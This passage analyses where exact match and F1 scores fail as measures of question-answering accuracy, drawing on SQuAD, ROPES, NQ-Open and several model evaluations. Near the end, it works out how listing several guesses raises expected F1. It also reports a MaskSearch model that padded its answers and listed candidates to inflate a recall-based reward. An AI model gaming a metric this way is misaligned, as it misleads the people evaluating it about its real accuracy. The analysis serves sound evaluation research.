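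The raters mostly agreed. When a combination had more than one rating, the raters were unanimous over 88% of the time, and two ratings picked at random agreed 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.84, just above the customary minimum of 0.8. However, Bulian and colleagues collected repeat ratings only for XLNet's answers. BiDAF made more serious mistakes, and nobody checked whether raters agreed as well about those.

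Bulian and colleagues then compared each metric's verdict with the raters'. F1 isn't a verdict, so they first counted a candidate as equivalent if its F1 reached 0.5, and then tried the cut-off that worked best on the training questions, which was 0.2. On the development questions the results were:

| Metric | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|
| EM | 54% |
| F1, cut-off at 0.5 | 76% |
| F1, cut-off tuned on training questions | 84% |

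EM's 54% is only the share of candidates that the raters rejected, because EM gives every candidate a 0. A program that rejected every answer without reading it would do equally well.

EM becomes less reliable as systems improve, because better systems' misses are more often acceptable. It matched 61% of the ratings of BiDAF's answers, 44% for XLNet and 41% for Luke. F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 declined less, from 79% for BiDAF to 77% for XLNet and 75% for Luke. When a good system's answer is a near miss, an EM of 0 is therefore more likely to be wrong than right.

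### How close each score comes to human judgement

Most answers match a reference, so a metric can score near misses badly and still give a reasonable total. The next table shows the scores for the whole development set. The human score counts an answer as correct if it matched a reference or the raters accepted it. The last two columns cover only the answers that didn't match, and come from the same subtraction as before.

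| System | EM | F1 | Human score | Average F1 of non-matching answers | Share of them that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 71.62 | 80.79 | 83.25 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| XLNet | 88.60 | 94.15 | 96.67 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Luke | 89.76 | 94.99 | 96.76 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

F1 is between 1.8 and 2.5 points below the human score for all three systems, while EM is between 7 and 11.6 points below it. F1 also measures progress better. XLNet beats BiDAF by 13.4 points on both human judgement and F1, but by 17.0 on EM. Part of XLNet's lead on EM must come from choosing the same span as the annotators more often, rather than from being right more often.

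Neither EM nor F1 compares the top systems well. Luke leads XLNet by 1.2 points on EM and 0.8 on F1, but by only 0.1 on the human score, which has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way. The raters couldn't tell the two systems apart, so a researcher who chose Luke for its higher EM or F1 would mostly be choosing it for how it selects answer spans rather than for better answers.

F1 is still too low because it gives non-matching answers less credit than the raters did, as the last two columns show. BiDAF failed to match a reference on 28.38% of the questions. F1 gave those answers 9.17 points in total, or 0.32 each, while the raters accepted enough of them to add 11.63 points, or 0.41 each. (The accepted shares that Bulian and colleagues list directly are slightly lower, at 40% for BiDAF and 66% and 67% for the two stronger systems.) The shortfall per answer is about twice as large for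 the two stronger systems, but their F1 totals are close to the human score, mainly because they have so few non-matching answers.

All of these answers are spans copied from a passage. A system that writes its own answers will produce fewer exact matches, which makes EM even less suitable. But its answers may also share fewer words with the reference, so there's no reason to expect F1 to stay within 2.5 points of human judgement.

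### More references, higher F1

F1 comes this close only because SQuAD's development questions have several references, three on average and up to six. Bulian and colleagues scored the same answers again with one reference per question:

| System | F1, one reference | F1, all references | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 73.31 | 80.79 | 7.48 |
| XLNet | 86.63 | 94.15 | 7.52 |
| Luke | 87.30 | 94.99 | 7.69 |

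With one reference per question, F1 is nine to ten points below the human score instead of about two points. Anyone building a test this way should therefore expect F1 to be well below the share of answers people would accept.

This does little harm when every system is scored against the same references, because all three gained almost the same amount. XLNet leads BiDAF by 13.3 points with one reference and by 13.4 with all of them. It matters more when the number of references differs, as it does between two datasets, or between people and machines on SQuAD. Rajpurkar and colleagues had to remove the human answer being scored from the references, because it would otherwise have matched itself. So if a question had three answers, the person had two chances to match and a system had three.

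Nobody seems to have measured how much that one reference adds to a score. But if going from one reference to about three adds 7.5 points of F1, the last one could easily add more than 0.35 points of EM, which was Microsoft's lead over people in January 2018. With the same number of references, people might still have been ahead on both scores.

Trischler and colleagues' result is another reason to be careful with human scores. Their four readers got 65.0% EM and 80.7% F1 on SQuAD's development set, where Rajpurkar and colleagues had reported 80.3% and 90.5%. Trischler and colleagues used different readers and compared their answers with only the second group of crowdworkers' responses, so it isn't clear how much each change contributed to the lower scores. F1 fell less than EM, by 9.8 points rather than 15.3, but that is still more than the gap between people and most of the systems said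 to rival them.

CoQA, a dataset of questions asked in conversation, addresses the mismatch by leaving out one reference at a time. Each test question has four references. In each of four rounds, the scoring program omits a different reference and takes the candidate's highest F1 against the other three. It then averages the four results, as the formula in *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering* (2019) shows. A system therefore has three references to match in each round, as many as a person has when their own answer is the fourth. Suppose a candidate has an F1 of 1 against one reference and 0.5 against the other three. SQuAD's method gives it 1. CoQA's gives it 1 in the three rounds that include the matching reference and 0.5 in the round that doesn't, for an average of 0.875.

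Collecting those references took some care, because in a conversation each answer affects the next question. In one example from *CoQA* (2018), "A Republican candidate" would have been a valid answer, but nobody who heard it would then have asked which party he belonged to. *CoQA* therefore showed each new worker the original answer after every question and asked them to guess the original answer to the next one. In a pilot, this raised the human F1 by 5.4%. Because the extra references are partly attempts to reproduce the first one, they probably cover fewer possible wordings than four independent answers would.

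### F1 is not a degree of correctness

An answer with an F1 of 0.6 isn't necessarily twice as good as one with 0.3, so F1 can mislead readers who treat it as a grade. Breck and colleagues had the same worry about recall in 2000, and the ratings from Bulian and colleagues support it.

The paper is inconsistent about how strong this result is. In the introduction, Bulian and colleagues write that the ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers is similar for all non-zero values of F1. Later they write that raters accepted almost all answers with an F1 above 0, which is hard to reconcile with the rejected high-scoring answers they describe on the same page. Their histogram of F1 scores supports a more modest conclusion, that most answers raters called completely different have an F1 of 0 and that every band above 0 contains a sizeable share of accepted answers.

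Lowering the F1 cut-off for accepting an answer from 0.5 to 0.2 raised agreement with the raters by almost nine points. Since this changes the verdict only for answers that score between those values, the raters must have accepted most of them, even though F1 gives them less than half marks. F1 can also score an answer that raters rejected higher than one they accepted. Raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" where the reference was just "HIV/AIDS" (F1 of 0.29), but rejected "June" where the reference was "every June" (F1 of 0.67).

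For a single short answer, F1 is mostly useful for showing whether there is any real overlap with the reference answer. The average over a whole dataset is more trustworthy because the credit F1 withholds from good answers partly cancels the credit it gives to bad ones. The average can therefore be within 2.5 points of the human score even if F1 misjudges many individual answers.

One could therefore count every answer with an F1 of at least 0.2 as correct. On SQuAD, this rule would agree with human judgments more often than a cut-off of 0.5, but it is very lenient. A single shared word is enough if the two answers total no more than ten tokens. Even the 17-token sentence from the first section, which a system copied whole when the reference answer was "within a cloud", would pass with 0.21. The rule works for systems trained to return short spans but would be easy to exploit otherwise.

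### When exact match is preferable

Partial credit makes sense when an answer can be partly right, or when two people would phrase it differently or include more or less of the text, but many answers aren't like that. "12 March 2009" has an F1 of 0.67 against "12 March 2008", as high as "monsoon trough" gets against the longer version, even though the date is wrong. The same goes for most numbers and for people with similar names. SQuAD's crowdworkers also agreed most on these kinds of answers, so there are fewer harmless differences that deserve partial credit.

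EM is also the natural choice when the answer has to come from a fixed list. On a survey scale, "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" share half their words, so F1 gives half credit to a system that confuses them, when it should get no credit. If every option is a single word and the system returns only one word, EM and F1 are identical, so there is no reason to use F1, which is more complicated.

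Exact match (EM) works for dates and names only if the form of the answer is as fixed as its content. EM rejects "in 1996" when the reference is "1996", and "Einstein" when it is "Albert Einstein". Asking for a four-digit year avoids the first problem, and accepting a list of alternative names, as TriviaQA does, reduces the second. Without such precautions, EM partly measures whether the system happened to use the expected format.

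EM is also easy to interpret. Bulian and colleagues describe it as a pessimistic lower bound on accuracy. Apart from bad references and the occasional false match from normalisation, an EM of 71.6% means that at least 71.6% of the answers are right. An F1 of 80.8% gives no such bound, because it could come from a system that is completely right on 80.8% of the questions or from one that gets about four fifths of the words right on all of them.

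## Correct answers that score low

A system that writes its own answers can be right without using any of the reference's words. Here are eight correct answers that get an EM of 0, with the F1 they would get under SQuAD's rules:

| What differs | Reference | Candidate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Peking | Jicheng | 0 |
| Form of the name | Lionel Messi | Leo Messi | 0.5 |
| Units | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 |
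| Numeral or word | 2 | Two field goals between 25 and 40 yards were made | 0 |
| Sentence for "no" | no | He never graduated from the university | 0 |
| Added detail | location | the location of Warsaw within the border region of several big floral regions | 0.17 |
| Word already in the question | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.8 |
| Word order | 8 September 2010 | September 8, 2010 | 1 |

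The pairs about sea levels, Tesla's studies, Warsaw's plants and retiring teachers come from Bulian and colleagues. The example of Jicheng, an old name for Beijing, comes from *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023). The field goals come from *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The footballer and the date come from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023).

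Half of these answers share no words with the reference, so F1 gives them zero, as EM does. "Queen Bees" and "women", from the first section, have the same problem. The sea-level passage gives both measurements, one after the other, so an annotator could just as well have highlighted the metres.

More reference answers would help with some of these. A list of alternative names, like TriviaQA's, could include "Leo Messi". But Kamalloo and colleagues point out that the knowledge bases people use to build such lists are unlikely to contain numbers or common phrases, and nobody can list every sentence that means "no".

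Ignoring word order raises the F1 score in the last row. The full candidate in Wang and colleagues' example was a sentence, "Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2010." Its six extra words lower F1 to 0.5, although the answer is still correct.

### The length penalty

Extra words lower F1 by a predictable amount. Suppose the reference has g tokens and the candidate has n tokens, including all g of the reference's. Recall is g/g = 1 and precision is g/n, so

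F1 = 2g / (n + g)

Kamalloo and colleagues give the example "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", for which the reference answer is "1995". The candidate answer has seven tokens after normalisation removes "the", so F1 is 2 × 1 / (7 + 1) = 0.25.

If an answer contains all g reference tokens plus k extra ones, its F1 is 2g / (2g + k). The score therefore depends on the ratio of extra tokens to reference tokens. It falls to 0.5 when there are twice as many extra tokens as reference tokens, which takes only two extra tokens if the reference is one word.

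| Reference length | 1 extra token | 6 extra | 20 extra | 100 extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 2 tokens | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 5 tokens | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Conversational models lose the most because they usually answer in sentences and often add text beyond the answer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) lists some common additions: repeating the user's question, general caveats, and openings such as "Great question!" Putting that opening before the sentence about Michael Jordan would lower its F1 from 0.25 to 0.2. EM scores these answers 0 because a single extra word makes the strings differ.

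Because F1 penalizes extra words, a model that is always right can score below one that is usually wrong. If every reference is one word long, a model that always answers correctly in seven-token sentences containing that word averages an F1 of 25%. A model that answers in one word and is right only 30% of the time averages 30%.

*SanSi* (2026) trained a model to write answers using a reward that often treated an answer as equal to the same answer with an extra word. Under one version of the reward, the average answer grew from 2.6 words to 5.5. EM fell by 22.9 points, to 9.6, and F1 by 10.4 points, to 29.1, but the share of answers graded correct barely changed, from 37.0% to 37.5%. Someone looking only at F1 would conclude that training had made the model considerably worse.

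Looking at precision and recall separately can help catch correct answers that lose points for extra words. *Where Prefill Expert Reduction Hurts MoE Models* (2026) tests halving the number of "experts", or sub-networks, that the language model Qwen3 uses on each token while reading the prompt, which saves computation. On 2,000 HotpotQA questions, precision fell by 4.87 points but recall by only 1.09. The model still found the answer nearly as often, but its answers grew from 2.33 to 2.49 words on average. Because the reference answers are so short, even a fraction of a word per answer affects F1.

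### Answers that improve on the reference

Some extra words make an answer better. If someone asks why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, "location" is a poor answer, and the longer candidate in the table explains what is special about the location. Its F1 is 2/12, or 0.17. (Bulian and colleagues give 0.14 because they count the two "the"s.)

The F1 is still 0.17 if the long answer is the reference and a system returns "location", although the system has left out nearly everything the reader wanted to know. The long answer can replace the short one, but not the other way round, and F1 can't show this difference because it is symmetric.

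A candidate also scores lower when it omits an irrelevant or misleading phrase that an annotator highlighted along with the answer. The candidate is better than the reference, but the omission reduces its recall and therefore its F1.

Giving recall more weight than precision would make the score asymmetric but wouldn't solve the problem. It would reward padding as well as useful detail, and it would penalise omissions more, including harmless ones like the missing "teachers". A metric can distinguish useful additions from useless ones only if it takes the question into account.

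### A language model that went from last place to fourth

In 2023, Kamalloo and colleagues measured how much these problems distort a comparison between systems. They took 301 of the 3,610 test questions in NQ-Open and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten searched Wikipedia for passages and had learned to give short answers. The other two were versions of InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model from before ChatGPT, answering from memory. One was prompted without examples and the other with 64 example questions and their answers.

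Two of the researchers judged all 1,490 distinct answers. They saw only the question and an answer, without knowing which system had produced it or whether it was a reference, and they could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 answers, or 13.6%, and a third person settled those. These are five of the 12 systems:

| System | EM | F1 | Human judgement | Rank by EM | Rank by human judgement |
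|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 | 12 | 4 (tied) |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 | 11 | 1 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 | 10 | 12 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 73.1 | 4 (tied) | 2 (tied) |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 | 1 | 2 (tied) |

EM marked as wrong more than four fifths of the correct answers that InstructGPT gave without examples, and F1 was 43.9 points too low. Both metrics put the two versions of InstructGPT in the last two places. InstructGPT's 2.7-point lead could be due to chance, since there were only 301 questions, but its rise from near the bottom of the table to the top is too large to be due to chance.

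To compare the rankings, Kamalloo and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The correlation with human judgement was poor, at 0.23 for EM and 0.37 for F1. Most of the disagreement comes from the two InstructGPT entries. Leaving them out and recalculating from the published scores gives about 0.66 for EM and 0.84 for F1. So F1 ranked the ten short-answer systems fairly well, even though it underestimated all of them, but it failed when some systems wrote in a different style from the rest.

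The researchers also sorted the 493 correct answers that EM had missed:

- **Same meaning, different words (50.3%).** This group includes answers with a word or phrase more or less than the reference, such as "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" (11.4% of all the missed answers), explanatory answers that contain the reference (10.1%), and different forms of a name (9.3%).
- **Questions with many possible answers (20.6%).** Asked for an example of a government monopoly in the United States, a system named the Postal Service, which wasn't among the references.
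- **A different level of detail (15.0%).** Both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" say when the 50th star joined the American flag. F1 is 0.5. "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" both say where the Citrus Bowl takes place, but F1 is 0.
- **Problems with the data (about 14%).** Some questions were ambiguous, such as when the next episode of a series airs, and some references were simply wrong.

That leaves less than 1% for numbers that are approximately equal, such as "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees". The 10.1% for explanatory answers probably understates the effect of length, because the researchers classified a long answer by the part that answered the question. A long sentence containing a synonym would count as a synonym.

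Roughly a third of these failures involve questions with many correct answers or problems in the data. They would remain even if every system answered in one or two words. Because they come from the questions and reference answers, a better way of comparing strings can't do much about them.

Kamalloo and colleagues also tested an older remedy, using string patterns that can cover several phrasings as reference answers, on 444 questions from the 2002 TREC track. Scoring with these patterns ranked seven systems in the same order as people did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT, but still underestimated accuracy by 9.9 points on average.

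Ho and colleagues later took the answers from eight open models that EM had marked wrong and grouped them by answer type. For every type except dates, a language model acting as judge accepted more than half of these answers. On some of their datasets, EM and F1 ranked a smaller Qwen model above a larger one.

### Asking for a short answer

Asking for a short answer in the prompt raises scores. *Reasoning Court* (2025) reports a test on 500 HotpotQA questions in which a model scored 0% on EM and 11.1% on F1 without an instruction to be concise, and 28.4% and 41.8% with one. A correct answer of 34 tokens would get an F1 of 11.1% against a two-token reference, so a model could get the lower scores even if all its answers were correct. The test doesn't show how many of the answers that still failed to match exactly were correct.

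Giving InstructGPT 64 examples taught it what an answer should look like, and raised its EM by 21.3 points and its F1 by 23.0. Its accuracy as judged by humans rose by only 4.4 points, so most of the improvement was in the form of the answers. Even with the examples, F1 was 25.3 points below the accuracy humans gave it.

Another option is to let the model answer freely and have a program extract the answer from the response. This can't work if the response doesn't contain the reference's wording. Containment match gives full credit whenever the reference appears anywhere in the candidate, so its results show roughly how well extraction could work. Wang and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5, two versions of ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Its scores were 14.5 to 17 points below human judgement on Natural Questions, and 7 to 8 points below on TriviaQA, where the lists of alternative names probably narrowed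 the gap.

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested extraction on 36 open models in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They told each model to end its response with "Final answer:" and the exact span from the passage, then extracted the text after that label. They compared this text with the reference using ROUGE-L, an overlap score that also depends on word order, so the figures are not directly comparable with F1. They used a language model to judge whether the answers were correct, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators 97.5% of the time.

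Answers extracted from the output of Llama-3, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 models scored 12 to 31 points too low on average across SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA, DROP and CoQA. The smallest Llama model lost most of its points because it often failed to write "Final answer:" in a usable form. The largest Gemma model almost always followed the format but still lost 28.7 points, all when its answers were compared with the reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute many of these losses to models putting too much text after the "Final answer:" label.

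They also tried a stricter prompt that allowed nothing except the final answer, and one with no format at all. The table gives the percentage of answers that the language model judged correct, averaged over all 36 models:

| Dataset | No required format | Free text, then final answer | Final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 86.7 | 76.5 | 71.3 |
| HotpotQA | 82.4 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
| DROP | 64.5 | 60.2 | 48.4 |
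| SQuAD 2.0 | 62.0 | 53.5 | 44.7 |

Requiring a bare answer seems to lower models' accuracy by 15 to 17 points compared with requiring no format. Some of this drop is surely real, especially on DROP, where a model may need to work through a calculation before answering. But the strict prompt also requires an exact span, which is impossible when the answer is a sum that doesn't appear in the passage. A longer response also gives the judge more chances to find something acceptable. The average includes models with as few as 135 million parameters, which struggle to follow instructions, so stronger models may lose less.

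### What newer models still lose

In *SAGE-QA*, Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026) come closest to a fair test of short-answer prompting with strong models. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, about half of them unanswerable. An optimisation program had refined the prompt, and the fixed output format allowed only an identifier and the answer. Even so, Claude gave 888 answers to answerable questions that didn't match any reference, and Gemini gave 599.

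Another language model, gpt-6-luna, then rated each of these answers twice. For one rating, it received only the references and the candidate answer, and scored how closely their meanings agreed. For the other, it received the passage, the question and the candidate answer, but no references, and scored whether the passage supported the answer and whether the answer was complete.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
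|---|---|---|
| Answers that didn't match | 888 | 599 |
| Equivalent to a reference | 35.5% | 41.2% |
| Partly equivalent | 55.5% | 45.9% |
| Weakly related or unrelated | 9.0% | 12.9% |
| Complete and supported by the passage | 95.3% | 94.0% |

The largest group is "partly equivalent", meaning the candidate omits something meaningful from the reference or adds something meaningful to it. The judge accepted most of these answers once it had the question and the passage. This would make sense if many of them were like "secondary school" for "secondary school teachers", which looks incomplete until one reads the question.

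The true share of correct answers probably lies between the two ratings. The first is too strict because it ignores the question. The second may be too lenient, since the same judge also accepted over 90% of the answers that the models gave to questions labeled unanswerable. Either many of SQuAD's labels are wrong or the judge accepts too many wrong answers, and Sekharan and colleagues didn't have people check which.

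These misses changed the ranking. Gemini led by 1.45 points on exact match, but Claude led by 92.81 to 91.67 when answers got full or partial credit for matching in meaning.

Training on the dataset removed far more mismatches than prompting did. Sekharan and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on 87,000 SQuAD questions, and its EM rose from 56.88 to 90.94, above both of the larger models. Part of the gain came from learning when to decline to answer, but its exact matches on the 4,990 answerable questions also rose, from 3,236 to 4,681, while Claude had 3,937. The small model probably learned where SQuAD's annotators tend to start and end an answer, since it is unlikely to understand Wikipedia paragraphs better than Claude does.

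## Wrong answers that score high

F1 also makes the opposite mistake. It counts the words that two answers share, whatever those words are, so an answer that gets one crucial word wrong can keep most of its marks. Here are seven wrong answers, with the F1 they would get under SQuAD's rules:

| What is wrong | Reference | Candidate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names exchanged | France beat Croatia | Croatia beat France | 1 |
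| "Not" dropped | I am not writing my paper in Vancouver | I am writing my paper in Vancouver | 0.93 |
| "Not" added | compatible with Mac | not compatible with Mac | 0.86 |
| Different claim | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.83 |
| Year | the night of 14 April 1912 | the night of 14 April 1911 | 0.80 |
| First name | Lauren McGraw Wagner | Laurel McGraw Wagner | 0.67 |
| Number | three items | five items | 0.50 |

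The football result and the April date are invented. The pair about Vancouver comes from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020). The pairs about the Mac and the items come from *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The example about Lauren Wagner, who illustrated an Oz book, comes from *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

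The fourth row is from Bulian and colleagues, who give its F1 as 0.84. The question asks how two classes of computing problems, NP and co-NP, are related, and the candidate answers with a statement about a third class, P. Each answer has six tokens, since normalisation turns "co-NP" into "conp", and the two answers share five. Four of these, "is", "not", "equal" and "to", would appear whichever two classes were compared. The fifth, "NP", comes first in one answer and last in the other. If position mattered, "NP" would not count and F1 would be 0.67.

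Because every token has the same weight, the cost of a fatal error depends only on how long the answers are. Suppose the reference has n tokens and the candidate gets one of them wrong. Then n − 1 tokens match on each side, and

F1 = (n − 1) / n

One wrong word lowers F1 to 0.5 in a two-word answer but only to 0.9 in a ten-word answer. Leaving out a word lowers it even less, because the candidate's remaining words all match. For an n-word reference, F1 is then 2(n − 1) / (2n − 1), so an answer that omits only the "not" from a ten-word reference scores about 0.95. Wrong answers are therefore more likely to score high on datasets with sentence-long references than on SQuAD, where most answers are short.

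Wan and colleagues found a wrong answer in mathematics that received an F1 of 1. The reference was 2ℤ, the even integers, and the candidate was ℤ₂, the integers modulo 2. Their program seems to split formulas at punctuation marks, which leaves the same pieces in a different order. SQuAD's program would have joined each formula into a single token and scored the pair 0.

EM is 0 for all seven answers in the table. It scores a wrong answer as correct only when normalisation creates a false match, such as "$15 million" for "$1.5 million".

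### Choosing between two similar answers

False credit matters most when a system's most likely mistake resembles the right answer. This is usually the case in ROPES, a dataset of 14,322 questions that Lin, Tafjord and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations*. Each question comes with a background passage, for example on how animals pollinate flowers more efficiently than the wind does, and a situation to apply it to. In one situation, category A flowers spread pollen by wind and category B flowers spread it some other way, and the question is which category is more likely to have brightly coloured petals. Lin and colleagues encouraged writers to produce questions in pairs, with a tiny change to the question reversing the answer. Most questions therefore have two sensible answers, which often differ by a single letter.

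Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation*, tested F1 on this dataset. They trained BERT, a language model, to pick answers from the text and took 500 of its predictions that didn't exactly match the reference. Two of the researchers rated how closely each prediction captured the information in the reference, from 1 to 5. About 400 of the 500 got a 1. The two raters agreed almost perfectly, which isn't surprising because most of the answers were plainly wrong.

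The Spearman correlation between F1 and these ratings was 0.59, where 1 means that both rank the answers in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. On SQuAD, Bulian and colleagues got 0.72 for answers that weren't exact matches, but they asked raters yes-or-no questions, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. F1 still did better on ROPES than the other scores Chen and colleagues tried. One likely reason is that some wrong answers there, such as "more" for "less", share no words with the reference, so F1 correctly gives them 0.

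Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about two exercise tips. Only tip A involves lifting weights, and the question asks which tip would not make the muscles bigger. The reference is "tip B". The answer "tip A" is wrong, and the raters gave it 1 out of 5, but its F1 is 0.67.

When the reference is "tip B" and the system answers "tip A", normalisation shortens the answer to "tip" because it treats "A" as an article. The answer then has one token and the reference two, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 0.67. Without the shortening, one word of two would match and F1 would be 0.5. The score is also 0.67 when the reference is "tip A" and the system answers "tip B".

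Suppose a test consists entirely of such questions and a system flips a coin on each one. Half of its answers are right and get 1, and the rest get 0.67, so its EM is 50% and its F1 is about 83%. A system that is always wrong gets an F1 of 67%, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 90%. If the two answers are correct equally often, a system that answers "tip" to every question gets the same scores as the coin-flipping one, because "tip" is an exact match for "tip A".

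The coin-flipping system's score depends on the labels. With "village B" and "village C", normalisation removes nothing, a wrong answer gets 0.5, and the system gets an F1 of 75%. With "more" and "less" it gets 50%. ROPES mixes all of these kinds of label, so its chance level is hard to state exactly. Lin and colleagues' best model got an F1 of 61.6% on the test questions, compared with 89.0% for people. Lin and colleagues judged that the model did little better than picking one of the two sensible answers at random.

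In one of their comparisons, they trained a smaller model with and without the background passage, which it should need to answer the questions. Removing the passage lowered EM on the test questions from 35.8% to 33.7% but raised F1 from 45.5% to 46.1%. Both differences could easily be chance, but someone reading only the F1 column would conclude that the background was of no use.

### Listing several guesses

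A system that can't decide between answers can also give all of them. Suppose there are k possible one-word answers, all equally likely. A system that guesses one of them is right with probability 1/k, so its F1 averages 1/k. If it lists all k, the reference is always in the list, so recall is 1. Precision is 1/k, and

F1 = 2 × (1/k) × 1 / (1/k + 1) = 2 / (k + 1)

| Equally likely answers | Guess one | List all |
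|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The list always scores higher, and its advantage approaches a factor of two as k grows. Shorter lists help too. A list of m of the k answers contains the right one with probability m/k and then scores 2/(m + 1), for an average of (2/k) × m/(m + 1). This average rises with each added answer, but by less each time. Any such list scores zero on EM, so a system that lists its guesses loses the exact matches it might have got by luck.

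Listing two answers can raise the expected F1 even when one is more likely than the other. If two one-word answers have probabilities p and q, with p the larger, guessing the first averages p and listing both averages 2(p + q)/3, which is higher when q is more than half of p. A system that is 60% sure of "red" and 40% sure of "blue" should therefore answer "red, blue", for an average of 0.67 instead of 0.6. At 70% and 30%, it should answer "red". The comma doesn't affect the score, but a conjunction lowers it. "Red or blue" has three tokens and always gets 0.5, which is worse than guessing "red" in both cases.

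On an extractive task, a system can give two answers only by selecting a span that contains both and the words between them. If the two answers are equally likely and have g tokens each, with d tokens between them, the span has 2g + d tokens and its F1 is 2g / (3g + d). This exceeds the 0.5 expected from guessing one of them only if the gap is shorter than one answer (d < g). One-word answers would have to be adjacent. Two-word names joined by "and" would score 0.57, but most rival answers in a passage are much further apart.

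Answers in ROPES can be spans from the question, and some questions ask whether one thing would have "more or less" of something than another. A system that answers these with "more or less" gets an F1 of 0.5 every time, the same as it would average by choosing "more" or "less" at random.

Free-form answers have no such limit, since a system can put any words next to each other. *MaskSearch* (2025) describes a language model that was rewarded for token recall and learned to pad its answers with irrelevant material. A length penalty made the answers much shorter, but the model still raised its score by listing several candidates. Recall with a length penalty isn't the same as F1, but it rewards lists in a similar way.

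### How much credit is false

On SQuAD, F1 gives very little credit to systems that barely read the passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested two such systems when they released the dataset. One chose a random phrase from the passage. The other, called a sliding window, found the sentence that shared the most words with the question, then used another word-matching rule to pick a phrase from it. The table gives their scores on the development questions, along with those of a simple trained model (logistic regression) and of Lin and colleagues' smaller ROPES model without the background passage. The last column uses the same subtraction as the section on partial credit.

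| System | EM | F1 | Average F1 of non-matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, random phrase | 1.1 | 4.1 | 0.03 |
| SQuAD, sliding window | 13.2 | 20.2 | 0.08 |
| SQuAD, logistic regression | 40.0 | 51.0 | 0.18 |
| ROPES, no background passage | 40.7 | 59.3 | 0.31 |

A SQuAD passage contains many different phrases, and a random one seldom shares words with the reference. Random guessing therefore gets an F1 of only about 4%, so an F1 of 80% can't be mostly luck. The last two systems have nearly the same EM, but the one on ROPES has an F1 8.3 points higher. That model never saw the background, so the gap is more likely due to its wrong answers sharing more words with the right ones than to it being better at near misses.

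Results on the ROPES test set are consistent with this. According to *Multi-Step Inference for Reasoning Over Paragraphs* (2020), noun phrases, the category that includes "village A", make up 85% of the answers in the development set but only 47% in the test set. For Lin and colleagues' larger model, the gap between F1 and EM is 10.5 points on the development set and 5.7 on the test set.

Recent papers give many examples of wrong answers that score high but don't report how often this happens. Wan and colleagues compared F1 with a language model's judgments on 1,176 answers from a web-search agent. They list wrong dates and names that scored 0.67 and wrong formulas that scored 0.82 or more, along with a longer list of correct answers that scored 0, but they don't report how many answers fell into each group.

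Jiang and colleagues come closer to measuring the overall effect. They tested six systems that store and retrieve information from long conversations, and compared F1 with the scores from a language model that graded the same answers under three different sets of instructions. Three of the systems are enough to show the pattern:

| System | F1 | Language model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nemori | 0.502 | 0.602 to 0.781 |
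| SimpleMem | 0.268 | 0.289 to 0.298 |
| AMem | 0.116 | 0.480 to 0.512 |

For all six systems, F1 was lower than all three of the language model's scores, so correct answers lost more credit under F1 than wrong answers gained. SimpleMem also scored higher than AMem on F1, while the language model scored AMem well above SimpleMem. Jiang and colleagues suggest that F1 favours systems that repeat the original wording. The averages can't show whether SimpleMem got too much credit or AMem got too little, but AMem's F1 is about a quarter of its graded score, so AMem's lost credit probably explains most of the reversal.

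Averaging partly cancels the two kinds of error, as it did on SQuAD, but anyone looking for good examples among the highest-scoring answers may still find a wrong date ranked above a correct sentence. *ENGRAM* (2025), which describes another memory system, uses F1 only as a secondary measure because F1 misses such factual errors. It gives the example of "Fiona was born in March" against "Fiona is born in February", which scores 0.6.

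### Rules that withhold credit

Some scoring programs require an answer to meet a condition before it can get credit for shared words. HotpotQA's yes-or-no rule, for instance, applies only if one of the answers is a bare "yes" or "no", so it has no effect when both are sentences. *Adaptations of ROUGE and BLEU to Better Evaluate Machine Reading Comprehension Task* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two opposite answers, that the radiation from wireless routers "has an impact on people" and that it "has no impact on people". Written as full sentences, the two answers have an F1 of 0.94.

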